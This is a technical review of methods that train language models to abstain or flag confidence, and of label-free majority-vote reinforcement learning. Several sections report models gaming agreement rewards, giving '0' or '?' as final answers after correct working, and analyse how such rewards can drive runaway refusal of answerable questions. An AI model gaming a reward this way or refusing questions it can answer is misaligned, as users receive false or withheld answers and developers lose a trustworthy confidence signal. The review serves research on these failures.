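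Both basic measures are F1 scores, which take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that fall in N₁, and recall is the share of known questions that do. For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains. This gives

F1_ans = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

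F1_abs = 2N₅ / (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄)

and the reliability score F1_rel is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions before training. After training, it answers 45 of those 60 correctly and 5 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Of the other 40, it answers 15 and abstains on 25. F1_ans is 90/125 = 0.72, F1_abs is 50/75 = 0.67, and F1_rel is 0.69.

Because F1_rel is a harmonic mean, a model that never answers scores zero. A model that always answers also scores zero, even if it is right 99% of the time, because its F1_abs is zero. F1_rel therefore can't show whether training improved on an original model that answered everything. That comparison also requires accuracy, which An and Xu define as N₁ divided by the total number of questions.

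An and Xu designed F1_rel to replace the combined measure that Xu and colleagues used to evaluate RLKF. The older measure is a weighted average of accuracy and the share of questions not answered wrongly, where the weight on the second term is the share of questions answered. It has a serious fault. On a test of only unknown questions, a model that declines them all scores 0, while one that guesses wrongly on half and declines the rest scores 0.25. F1_rel handles this case only if one leaves out F1_ans, which is undefined for the first model and zero for the second. With F1_abs alone, the two models score 1 and 0.67.

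### From ParaRel to other questions

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 questions from ParaRel. They tested the models on other ParaRel questions and on three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of school science questions. They averaged each result over three runs.

Two of the comparisons show what reinforcement learning and the finer reward each contribute. SE-Tuning, An and Xu's name for a method by Tjandra and colleagues, trains a model to imitate labels chosen by semantic entropy. GRPO-SE also uses semantic entropy, but trains by reinforcement learning, with the same algorithm and sure-or-unsure format as FiSCoRe. Its reward depends on the entropy of the whole question, so it favors the same flag for all ten answers, whereas FiSCoRe can reward "sure" for one answer and "unsure" for another in the same group.

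Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA shows how much the methods differ. The right-hand column gives the accuracy-engagement distance (AED) introduced in the previous section, where lower is better. The original model's AED is calculated as if it answered every question. Each trained model's AED is the best its accuracy allows, as if it abstained on every question it didn't get right.

| Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA | Accuracy | AED |
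|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 0.32 |
| SE-Tuning | 24.0% | at least 0.54 |
| GRPO-SE | 47.3% | at least 0.37 |
| FiSCoRe | 61.7% | at least 0.27 |

SE-Tuning reduced the model's correct answers by almost two thirds. An and Xu's breakdown of the errors shows that this happened because, outside ParaRel, the model tends to abstain on many questions it could have answered. Reinforcement learning reversed about half of the drop, and the finer reward reversed most of the rest.

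These losses contrast with the results of Tjandra and colleagues, who found that the same kind of labels improved average AED on unfamiliar question sets. SE-Tuning does badly here by AED too, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference. The training data probably explains it, because Tjandra and colleagues' training questions resemble their test sets more than ParaRel's templates do. Their training may also have done less damage because it was lighter. They used far fewer questions and fine-tuned only a small add-on to the model's weights, and their models didn't fully fit even the training labels.

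GRPO-SE also made Llama worse by AED, no matter how few errors the trained model made. FiSCoRe improves on the original model only if it gets fewer than about 23% of the questions wrong. AED penalizes guessing only lightly, so a user who strongly wants to avoid errors might still prefer any of the trained models. But the losses in accuracy are large enough that a higher reliability score does not by itself show that a model improved.

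The results for Qwen allow a closer comparison of the two rewards:

| Qwen2.5-7B | F1_rel, GRPO-SE | F1_rel, FiSCoRe | Accuracy, GRPO-SE | Accuracy, FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (in domain) | 79.0 | 76.6 | 31.7% | 51.9% |
| TriviaQA | 72.0 | 81.1 | 41.6% | 51.3% |
| Natural Questions | 55.3 | 66.8 | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| SciQ | 61.0 | 64.6 | 57.3% | 58.0% |

FiSCoRe has better reliability on all three unfamiliar sets, by 4 to 12 points. An and Xu attribute this to the finer reward, which they describe as the primary difference between the two methods. That seems broadly right, but GRPO-SE also used the training set prepared for SE-Tuning, so the reward may not be the only difference.

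Two examples in the paper show what the finer reward is meant to do. Asked which mythical beings were said to live on the slopes of Mount Etna, Llama gives the right answer, Cyclops, in seven samples and Centaurs in three. After GRPO-SE training, it marks all ten "sure". After FiSCoRe training, it marks Cyclops "sure" and Centaurs "unsure" every time. The other question asks for Coca-Cola's juice brand, Minute Maid. Both trained models are right in six samples out of ten, but GRPO-SE marks five of those six "unsure", while FiSCoRe marks all six "sure" and the four wrong ones "unsure". This directly helps a user who draws a single answer, because the label applies to that answer rather than to the question as a whole.

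FiSCoRe trails some other methods on ParaRel, the dataset used for training. R-Tuning's reliability score with Llama was 79.0, against 74.3 for FiSCoRe, and GRPO-SE beat FiSCoRe with Qwen. But R-Tuning's score fell to 49.5 on TriviaQA, where FiSCoRe scored 70.8. A developer whose users will ask questions like those in the training set might reasonably choose R-Tuning, which is simpler. FiSCoRe also gives more wrong answers than SE-Tuning on datasets outside the training data, because it answers more questions.

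R-Tuning's collapse on TriviaQA seems to contradict the claim by Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method, that refusal is a skill that carries over to new tasks. But their main evidence came from models trained on five question sets together, and it used average precision, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A model can rank its answers well on a new question set and still set the threshold for refusing in the wrong place. Narrow training also had limits in their own experiments. When they trained LLaMA-7B on one half of ParaRel's subject areas and tested it on the other half, R-Tuning scored 74.6, below the 78.1 of ordinary fine-tuning.

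FiSCoRe also makes the model slower to use. Llama took about 35 seconds to answer 100 TriviaQA questions after FiSCoRe, compared with 16 after R-Tuning and 12 before training. Most of the extra time comes from the tags and the flag, which add about 13 tokens to every reply. This is a large increase for a four-token answer but would hardly matter for a paragraph. The model also has to write a full answer even when it is going to mark it "unsure", and this overhead doesn't shrink as answers get longer.

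An and Xu also find that, after FiSCoRe training, Llama answers more TriviaQA questions correctly than Qwen (61.7% against 51.3%) but has a lower reliability score (70.8 against 81.1). They conclude that having more knowledge doesn't make a model better at identifying which questions it can answer. Part of the reliability gap could arise because the score depends on the share of questions that are known. A model that makes the right choice on 80% of both known and unknown questions gets an F1_rel of 0.80 if half the questions are known, but 0.77 if 70% are. That would account for perhaps 3 of the 10 points, so their conclusion probably still holds.

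### How much of the gain comes from abstaining well?

A model can score higher because it chooses better when to abstain, abstains more or less often, or gives better answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might match the first's accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so these figures don't show which model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

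To correct for this, they compare methods at the same coverage. They take the model from before abstention training, rank its answers by a confidence signal and withhold the least confident until it answers as many questions as the trained model. At R-Tuning's coverage, averaged over three models and three question sets, R-Tuning got 29.0% of its answers wrong, while the original model with a cut-off on semantic entropy got 23.6% wrong. In these tests, training on refusal labels was worse than filtering the original model's answers, though filtering by semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to every question.

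TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, had a lower error rate than the starting model filtered by semantic entropy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the difference into how accurately each method abstained and the net number of wrong answers that training corrected. The methods abstained about equally accurately. The starting model had got 84.3% of the questions withheld by TruthRL wrong, and 84.6% of those withheld by semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came mostly from the corrected answers.

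They didn't test FiSCoRe, but its correctness reward has four times the weight of its confidence reward, so it is also unclear whether its gains come from better flags or better answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen trained with FiSCoRe beat GRPO-SE by 9 points in reliability and 10 points in accuracy. Better flags would raise both scores by keeping right answers that GRPO-SE discards, but so would better answers with equally good flags. Comparing FiSCoRe with a model trained only for correctness, at matched coverage, would help separate the two explanations.

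### What a two-valued flag says about calibration

Measuring calibration requires a numerical confidence, and "sure" doesn't provide one. FiSCoRe rewards "sure" equally for a cluster of five and a cluster of ten. A developer can assign a number afterwards by measuring how often answers marked "sure" are right in a validation set. If 85% are right, that figure will hold on average for similar questions, but it will be the same for an answer with a 60% chance of being right as for one with a 99% chance.

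It is easier to measure how well the flag separates right answers from wrong ones. Because the flag has only two values, its AUROC is the average of the share of right answers marked "sure" and the share of wrong answers marked "unsure". If these shares are 80% and 70%, the AUROC is 0.75.

The cut-off for "sure" is lower than it looks, because an answer counts towards its own cluster and needs only four matches among the other nine samples to reach five. If the model gives a particular answer 40% of the time, the chance of at least four matches is 52%, so "sure" is the better flag. The two flags have equal expected reward at about 39%. That threshold would be lenient even if agreement were a perfect guide to correctness, and models can give the same wrong answer consistently.

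Users can't adjust the cut-off either. A hospital that wants answers only at 90% confidence would have to retrain the model with a stricter rule, such as nine matching answers out of ten. An and Xu list the hand-set threshold as a limitation. *TIAR* makes the same criticism. It avoids both the threshold and the clustering by counting how many attempts succeed, which requires an answer key.

The flag has only two levels, but the probability the model assigns to the word "sure" can serve as a finer measure of confidence. In the original R-Tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues combined it with the probability of the answer to rank the model's replies. This suits a model trained by imitation, because if 70% of the training answers of a certain kind carry "I am sure", the model fits them best by giving those words a probability of 70%.

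FiSCoRe's reward has the opposite effect. Suppose an answer lands in a large cluster in 70% of groups. A model that says "sure" 70% of the time gets an average confidence reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always says "sure" gets 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "sure" towards 0 or 1, and the longer it continues, the less that probability reflects the model's confidence.

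## Rewarding agreement without an answer key

FiSCoRe relies on an answer key to keep the model trying to answer. Two other designs from 2025, EMPO and RESTRAIN, train on agreement alone. Both are meant to improve reasoning, not to teach abstention, and neither gives the model an option to decline. But both need a rule for groups of sampled answers that hardly agree, where "I don't know" may be the right response. EMPO leaves the most scattered groups out of training, while RESTRAIN makes every answer in them less likely.

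### Rewarding an answer by its cluster's share

For EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sort the G sampled answers into semantic clusters and reward each answer with its cluster's share of the group:

rᵢ = (size of answer i's cluster) / G

GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as usual. In the group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean over the ten answers is 0.46, the sum of the squared shares (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). The advantages are +0.78, −0.89 and −2.00. Answers in a cluster become more likely when the cluster's share is above that sum, so over many updates the largest cluster comes to dominate and the semantic entropy falls.

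EMPO trains on a question only if its semantic entropy H lies between two cutoffs:

δ_low < H < δ_high

The upper cutoff removes questions whose answers are too scattered to be a reliable guide. The lower one is meant to keep the model's answers varied and prevent reward hacking. The paper gives no values for either.

The researchers trained maths models on 20,000 problems, sampling seven answers to each, and general models on a broader set of reasoning questions, sampling twelve answers to each. In maths, a rule-based program can check whether two final answers match. For the general questions, they first used DeBERTa to compare answers, but it was too inaccurate and reward hacking was frequent, so they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for that task. The reward does not use an answer key, but the selection of general questions does, because the code drops questions whose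 reference answer is missing or long.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report that EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%. An earlier version of the paper gives somewhat lower maths figures, 30.7% before training and 48.1% after, and compares them with GRPO trained on the answer key, which reached 46.8%. EMPO led because it got three more questions right on AMC23, a 40-question test. On the other four maths sets, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 44.2% against 43.9%. Matching GRPO is still a strong result, because EMPO trains without the answer key.

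It is less clear how much the model learned. When Zhang and colleagues allowed many attempts per problem, the original model matched the trained one, so EMPO seems mostly to make a model settle on answers it could already produce. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on TriviaQA rose from 54.9% to 70.2% with EMPO, but the same step-by-step prompt alone raised the original model's score to 67.4%. EMPO also needs a model whose answers already agree to some extent. Llama 3 base models, which have had no training in following instructions, answered so inconsistently that training failed to converge.

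### Penalising groups without a consensus

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) uses a simpler label-free reward, which treats the most common answer as correct and gives 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that TTRL improved Qwen3-4B-Base at first but that training collapsed after about 50 steps.

Their own method counts the votes for the most common answer, M. If M is below a cutoff κ, it sets every reward in the group to zero and subtracts a fixed penalty δ from every advantage. Equal rewards give advantages of zero, so the result is simply

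Ãᵢ = −δ for every answer, if M < κ

If M reaches the cutoff, RESTRAIN treats each distinct answer in turn as the correct one, computes the advantages that would follow, and averages them. An answer with share fⱼ gets the weight

wⱼ = g(fⱼ) / Σ g(fₖ)

where g is a bell curve that rises with the share. Yu and colleagues want this weighting to preserve minority answers that may be right. With their preferred width for the curve (0.5), and its peak at a share of 1, the clusters of 6, 3 and 1 get advantages of +0.22, −0.29 and −0.42. The minority answers still lose ground, but much more slowly than under EMPO. A further weight shrinks the update on questions where a frozen copy of the original model disagreed with itself.

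The best settings were κ = 3, with 16 sampled answers per question, and δ = 1. The penalty therefore applies only when no answer appears three times. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 maths problems and tested it on four maths sets and two science sets:

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Four maths sets | Two science sets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| TTRL | 40.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
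| RESTRAIN | 46.1% | 60.6% | 51.0% |
| GRPO with the answer key | 49.0% | 56.2% | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN came within half a point of training with the answer key overall only because it scored higher on science, which wasn't in the training data. On maths it was about three points behind. With a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, against 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% with the key. The untrained model's six scores average 14.2%, though the paper's table prints 19.2%. The paper's most striking figure, a 140.7% gain on the AIME25 maths competition, is the relative increase from OctoThinker's 2.7% with TTRL to its 6.5% with RESTRAIN.

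One experiment comes close to directly comparing skipping scattered groups with penalising them. With δ = 0, a scattered group contributes nothing to training, much as if EMPO's upper cutoff had removed it. The average was 41.7% with δ = 0 and 51.0% with δ = 1.

The size of that gap is doubtful, though. It disappears at the neighbouring settings, where the average was 39.1% with δ = 2, 42.5% with κ = 2 and 43.0% with κ = 5. The researchers compared these settings on the same six test sets behind the headline result, which probably inflates the best score. The paper also reports identical scores on all six sets for κ = 8 and for a run without the label weighting, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

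Results like these have not shown when label-free training can be trusted. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled and lists the known failures, including collapse and the loss of correct answers when the consensus is wrong.

### Refusal as a self-consistent answer

Neither formula mentions refusals, but both have consequences for a model that is allowed to refuse. The following is a deduction from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose the model may reply "I don't know", and the judge puts all such replies in one cluster. EMPO then treats a refusal like any other answer, and three groups of eight come out as follows:

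| Group | Refusal: reward (advantage) | Answer: reward (advantage) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 refusals, 5 different answers | 3/8 (+1.29) | 1/8 (−0.77) | 1.67 |
| 3 refusals, 5 matching answers | 3/8 (−1.29) | 5/8 (+0.77) | 0.66 |
| 8 refusals | 1 (0) | none | 0 |

Training on the first group makes refusal more likely and all five answers less likely, even if one of them is right. Training on the second makes the answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. Abstention would therefore increase first on questions where the model's answers scatter. This is roughly what a developer would want, and nobody would have to label those questions as too hard.

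"I don't know" fits every question, while an answer like "Paris" fits very few, so making a refusal more likely on one question probably makes it more likely on others. Suppose this changes the second group to five refusals and three matching answers. The refusals and the answers then swap advantages, and training suppresses an answer it would have strengthened before. If that answer was right, the result is over-abstention.

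In the extreme case, a model refuses every question. Its responses all agree, so each earns a reward of 1, the most EMPO can give even to a model that knows every answer. Because these rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward does not move the model away from refusing.

The KL penalty would only weakly discourage this. If the original model refused 5% of the time, moving to constant refusal adds at most about 3 nats of divergence (ln 20). Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.02 for open-ended questions, which would make the penalty at most about 0.06. They left the penalty out of their maths runs.

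EMPO's upper entropy cutoff would help at first. The first group's entropy of 1.67 is 80% of the maximum for eight samples, so a cutoff of 1.5, say, would drop the question from training. The model would then not learn to refuse it, which prevents both runaway refusal and useful abstention. However, refusals lower the entropy. If refusals spread from other questions until this one gets five refusals and three different answers, its entropy is only 1.07. The question then returns to training with refusal as the dominant cluster, and the cutoff no longer prevents runaway refusal.

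The second group would usually pass both cutoffs, so its result would not change. The lower cutoff would remove the group of eight refusals, but that group's advantages are already zero. Dropping the question may make the problem worse, because it also removes that question's KL penalty, which was the only thing pulling the model back toward the reference model.

RESTRAIN's vote cutoff works no better if refusals count as votes. If the first group is doubled to the method's usual 16 samples, it has six refusals and ten different answers. M is then 6, well above the cutoff of 3, so the penalty doesn't apply. The label weighting gives each refusal an advantage of about +0.07 and each answer −0.04, which favors refusals as EMPO does, but much less strongly. If the ten answers match instead, each answer gets +0.19 and each refusal −0.32. If all 16 samples are refusals, M is as large as possible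 and every advantage is zero.

When the penalty applies, it affects refusals and answers within the group equally, but across many groups it still favours refusals. If a model refuses 10% of the time and otherwise never gives the same answer twice, a sampled refusal avoids the penalty when at least two of the other 15 samples are refusals, which happens 45% of the time. A sampled answer avoids it only when at least three of the others are refusals, which happens 18% of the time. Answers therefore lose probability faster than refusals do, so a penalty intended to discourage scattered guessing trains the model to refuse.

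Leaving refusals out of the vote count would keep the penalty on scattered answers, but the penalty would also apply to refusals in those groups. A developer who wanted abstention would have to exempt these refusals from the penalty and still stop refusals from winning elsewhere, for example with a reward under which matching refusals lose.

The size of all these effects depends on the judge. A judge that puts differently worded refusals in separate clusters, as DeBERTa often does, would weaken the effects until the model settled on a single wording.

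### Refusals in actual training runs

Neither paper reports a run in which the model had the option to refuse, and neither counts refusals. The EMPO paper does include an indirect measure, because TruthfulQA scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, and a reply like "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. After EMPO training, the evaluation rated 98.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers informative, compared with 98.2% for the untrained model with the same prompt, so refusals clearly did not become common. That doesn't contradict the deduction, since a model that hardly ever refuses will rarely produce two refusals in the same group, and a single refusal gains nothing from agreement.

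An example from a run without the KL penalty looks more like the predicted failure. Asked which Bond film has a title song by Rita Coolidge (*Octopussy*), the trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reasoned that there was none and gave "?" as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues present this as reward hacking. Like an admission of uncertainty, "?" can be repeated as the answer to any question, so it can earn a reward for agreement. But it isn't an honest admission, and here it followed a confident false statement.

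The closest published observation of refusals increasing under a reward for agreement comes from safety research. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with TTRL's majority-vote reward strengthened refusals of harmful requests where refusals already dominated, because refusals tend to agree while other replies vary. Whether "I don't know" would spread the same way under EMPO or RESTRAIN is untested.

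## How models game a reward for agreement

When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but gave "0" as its final answer. On a physics problem about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered "0". Both answers earned the full reward because every other answer sampled for the same question was also "0".

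Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report these examples in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained the model with TTRL's majority-vote reward, which gives credit only to answers that match the group's most common one. For each question, they sampled 16 answers for the vote and used eight of them for the update. The model improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps. The "0" answers come from step 846.

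### How a small lead grows

In the group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, majority voting gives the six matching answers a reward of 1 and the other four a reward of 0. The advantages are +0.82 and −1.22, so training makes the most common answer more likely and the others less likely.

The next group will then probably contain more of the leading answer, which makes that answer more likely to win the next vote. When only two answers compete and nine samples vote, the chance of winning rises faster than the answer's share:

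| Leading answer's share of samples | Chance that it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 55% | 62% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% |

When the rival answer wins, training favors it instead, but this happens less and less often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and calls the result "false-popular mode collapse" when the winning answer is wrong. The loop stops once every answer in the group agrees, because equal rewards produce no update. If the answers are all wrong, introducing an answer key at that point would not help, because they would still all receive the same reward.

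Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the result as a proposition. Let y* be the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability on a question x, and π(y* | x) that probability. If the trainer maximises the majority-vote reward by gradient ascent, then

π(y* | x) → 1

as training proceeds. Whether y* is right makes no difference to the proof's conclusion, so if it is wrong, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer.

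The proposition covers one question at a time. It predicts that the model will settle on the answer it gives most often to each question, which for the sucrose problem may well have been 68.4 grams. It doesn't explain why the model would give the same answer to every question, although the same paper warns that answering "0" to every maths problem would earn a majority-vote reward whether or not 0 was correct.

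This probably happens because all questions share the model's weights. When the 16 sampled answers to a question differ widely, two zeros can be enough to win the vote. Each such win makes "0" a little more likely on other questions, where it can then win more votes. The previous section described refusals spreading the same way. The KL penalty would hardly slow the spread, because Rahman and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001.

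A multiple-choice experiment provides more evidence that answers spread from one question to another. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for agreement on 64 questions with ten options each. The model ended up choosing the same letter for most of the questions, and on some questions where its answers had already collapsed onto one letter, it later switched to another.

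A reward that compares answers by meaning might also favor answers so vague that they all match, such as "a European city". The majority-vote experiments described here compare short final answers and did not test this possibility.

### Agreement without accuracy

Majority voting can raise accuracy even if the model learns nothing new. Suppose that on half of a set of questions, the right answer is the most common, with 60% of the samples. On the other half, a wrong answer is the most common, with 40%, and the right answer has 20%. A single sampled answer is right 40% of the time on average. If training makes the model give the most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 50%, because the model is always right on the first half. It is also always wrong on the second half, where it used to be right 20% of the time.

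The best way to check whether a model has learned more than to agree with itself is to compare it with the same model trained using an answer key. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From the Inside Out*, using Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster under majority voting than with the key. Accuracy stopped improving at around step 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling.

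Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority voting and to 62.7% with the answer key. The gap exaggerates the harm from voting, because the model with the key was trained on the answers to its own test questions and could memorise them. But if the ceiling means nearly all samples agreed, more than three quarters of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports a smaller gap between agreement and accuracy on a much larger set of maths problems. The average majority-vote reward equals the average share of answers that match the majority, so it measures agreement among the samples. In Qwen3-4B-Base, this share was 9 points above accuracy early in training and 15 points above it after 20 steps. In a parallel run with an answer key, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. If agreement is treated as confidence, only the model trained by voting became more overconfident.

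The risk is greatest on hard questions. Liao and colleagues found that the share of problems on which the majority answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty in three maths sets. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the majority of Qwen3-4B-Base's samples before training was wrong on about 25% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set. It was wrong on 66 of the 134 problems at the hardest level (49%) and on about 17% of the rest.

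Majority-vote training can still improve average accuracy on hard questions. In Liao and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH-500 from 22.3% to 47.0%, although accuracy on the easiest level rose far more, from 25.9% to 95.0%. Outside maths, the same training lowered another small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6% on logic puzzles that ask which of two characters always tells the truth and which always lies.

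### What exploration can prevent

A common remedy is to add an exploration term, which is any term in the reward or training objective that keeps the model's answers varied. Developers usually set its strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong it has to be for a single question with n possible answers.

In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample matches it, and a term with coefficient c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. There are three possible outcomes:

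- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to whichever answer was most likely at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving all n answers equally often.
- Between those values, the result depends on how large the leading answer's share was at the start.

For ten answers, the middle range of the coefficient c runs from 0.10 to 0.28. In this range, a leading answer with a share M below one half fails to take over if c is greater than M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers. With ten answers and a 30% share, c must be greater than about 0.23. The required c rises until the leader holds half the samples, so collapse is easiest to prevent early. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses, but not whether it does.

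A pull towards equal probability has a drawback, since a model that gives every answer equally often is useless. Hwang and Hwang tested an alternative that gives rare answers a bonus. An answer given by N of the G samples receives an extra c × ln(G/N).

To see how large c must be, take a group of eight in which seven samples agree and one differs. The majority-vote reward favours the seven by 1 point. The bonus gives the odd one out c × ln 8 and each of the others c × ln(8/7), so it favours the odd one by c × ln 7, or 1.95c. The odd answer therefore gains probability only if c is above 1/1.95, which is 0.51. The general threshold is

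c > 1 / ln(G − 1)

The bonus must be part of the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this group the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division increases the majority's lead from 1 to 3. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient about three times as high to overcome that lead.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them at the start. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its samples gave the same answer, and excluded problems that were already close to that threshold before training.

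Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division reduced this to less than 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, and 62% to 77% of the problems still collapsed.

The bonus prevented collapse but removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. A single answer was right 35.4% of the time before training, 48.1% after training with majority voting alone and 36.5% after training with the bonus. The 48.1% is close to what a model would get by always giving its original most common answer, which was right on half of the problems. With the bonus, however, the model gave at least one right answer in 32 attempts on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it.

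Those extra right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate scoring model chose among the 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. A developer who can generate 32 answers and run a scoring model would therefore have gotten higher accuracy by not training on these problems.

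### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

The majority-vote reward and the bonus depend on how often an answer appears, not on its content, so two answers with equal probability would stay equal throughout training. One answer could overtake another only if their probabilities first became equal, so the order of the answers never changes. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any smooth update rule that treats all answers alike, including rules with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output in general.

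Exploration can therefore determine whether the model commits to an answer and how firmly, but not which answer it commits to. Correcting a wrong majority answer requires a signal that distinguishes answers by something other than frequency, such as an answer key or a program that checks the working.

The proof applies to one question whose answer probabilities can move independently. In a real model, training on other questions can also change the order of those probabilities, as it did when answers in the multiple-choice test switched letters. This can replace a right answer with "0" or correct a wrong majority answer.

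### A weaker warning of error

Training for agreement can destroy the signal that abstention methods depend on. In the earlier example, agreement was 60% on questions where the leading answer was right and 40% where it was wrong. A developer could have set a threshold between the two and had the model abstain below it. After collapse, agreement is 100% on both kinds of question, so no threshold separates them.

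Collapse can leave little disagreement between samples. Hwang and Hwang checked for it with 32 samples per problem. If at least 95% of them agree, at most one can differ, so the semantic entropy is about 0.15 or less. Tjandra and colleagues tried no threshold below 0.25 when choosing questions for "I don't know", so their method would have labelled none of the collapsed problems as uncertain, even though majority voting had not made the leading answers more accurate on this set. FiSCoRe's confidence reward would also favour "sure" on all of them.

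An and Xu saw the opposite when they gave correctness no weight and the model marked almost everything "unsure". In both cases, the confidence signal no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

One precaution is to measure disagreement before training starts, or on a saved copy of the original model. The copy's answers still vary, so disagreement among them still signals that an answer may be wrong. But this disagreement reflects what the original model knew. If training taught the model something, it would abstain on some questions it can now answer.

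### The case that majority votes work

Majority-vote training often does as well as training with an answer key. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared the two on three models, using training problems separate from the test. On MATH-500, the models scored 51.0%, 67.8% and 78.2% with majority voting, and 51.8%, 67.4% and 78.2% with GRPO using the answer key. These results are hard to explain if every wrong majority teaches the model a wrong answer.

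*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the updates from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the model's weights, which all the questions share. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question came from that question's own update. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and it does harm only if the wrong votes on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

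To test this, the researchers computed two updates from the same sampled answers, one with majority-vote rewards and one with rewards based on the answer key. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After correction for sampling noise, the similarity was 1 within the margin of error for all five models, which came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

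The wrong votes cancelled because they were almost unrelated to each other. Unrelated errors from B questions add up in proportion to √B, while the useful part of the update grows in proportion to B because it has a shared direction. Once a batch is large enough, quadrupling it halves the relative size of the error. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this required well above about 50 questions, and the researchers used 256.

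A further test separated the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. The researchers started with correct rewards and flipped about 20% of them at random, and the cosine stayed at 1. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

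Training with votes corrected some wrong majority answers. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the correct majority answers became wrong. None of these problems was deliberately included in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

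The answer key still gave better final results. Across all of MATH-500, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the key. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 24 points with voting and 26 with the key. Majority voting therefore mostly made the model give its most common answers more often, while the key also changed which answers were most common.

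### When the votes stop cancelling

These results are compatible with the collapses described earlier because the runs differed in length and in how often they repeated questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that errors will accumulate when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. The paper's own run lasted 20 steps and covered less than a fifth of about 29,000 problems. The science run that ended in "0" used 1,024 questions in batches of 64, so it had gone through them about 30 times when performance collapsed. Hwang and Hwang's model went through its 128 problems 25 times.

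Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues' majority-vote run, which used the same model and 14,000 problems, collapsed after about 50 steps. The 20-step run stopped well before that point, but its errors from successive steps were still slightly related and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

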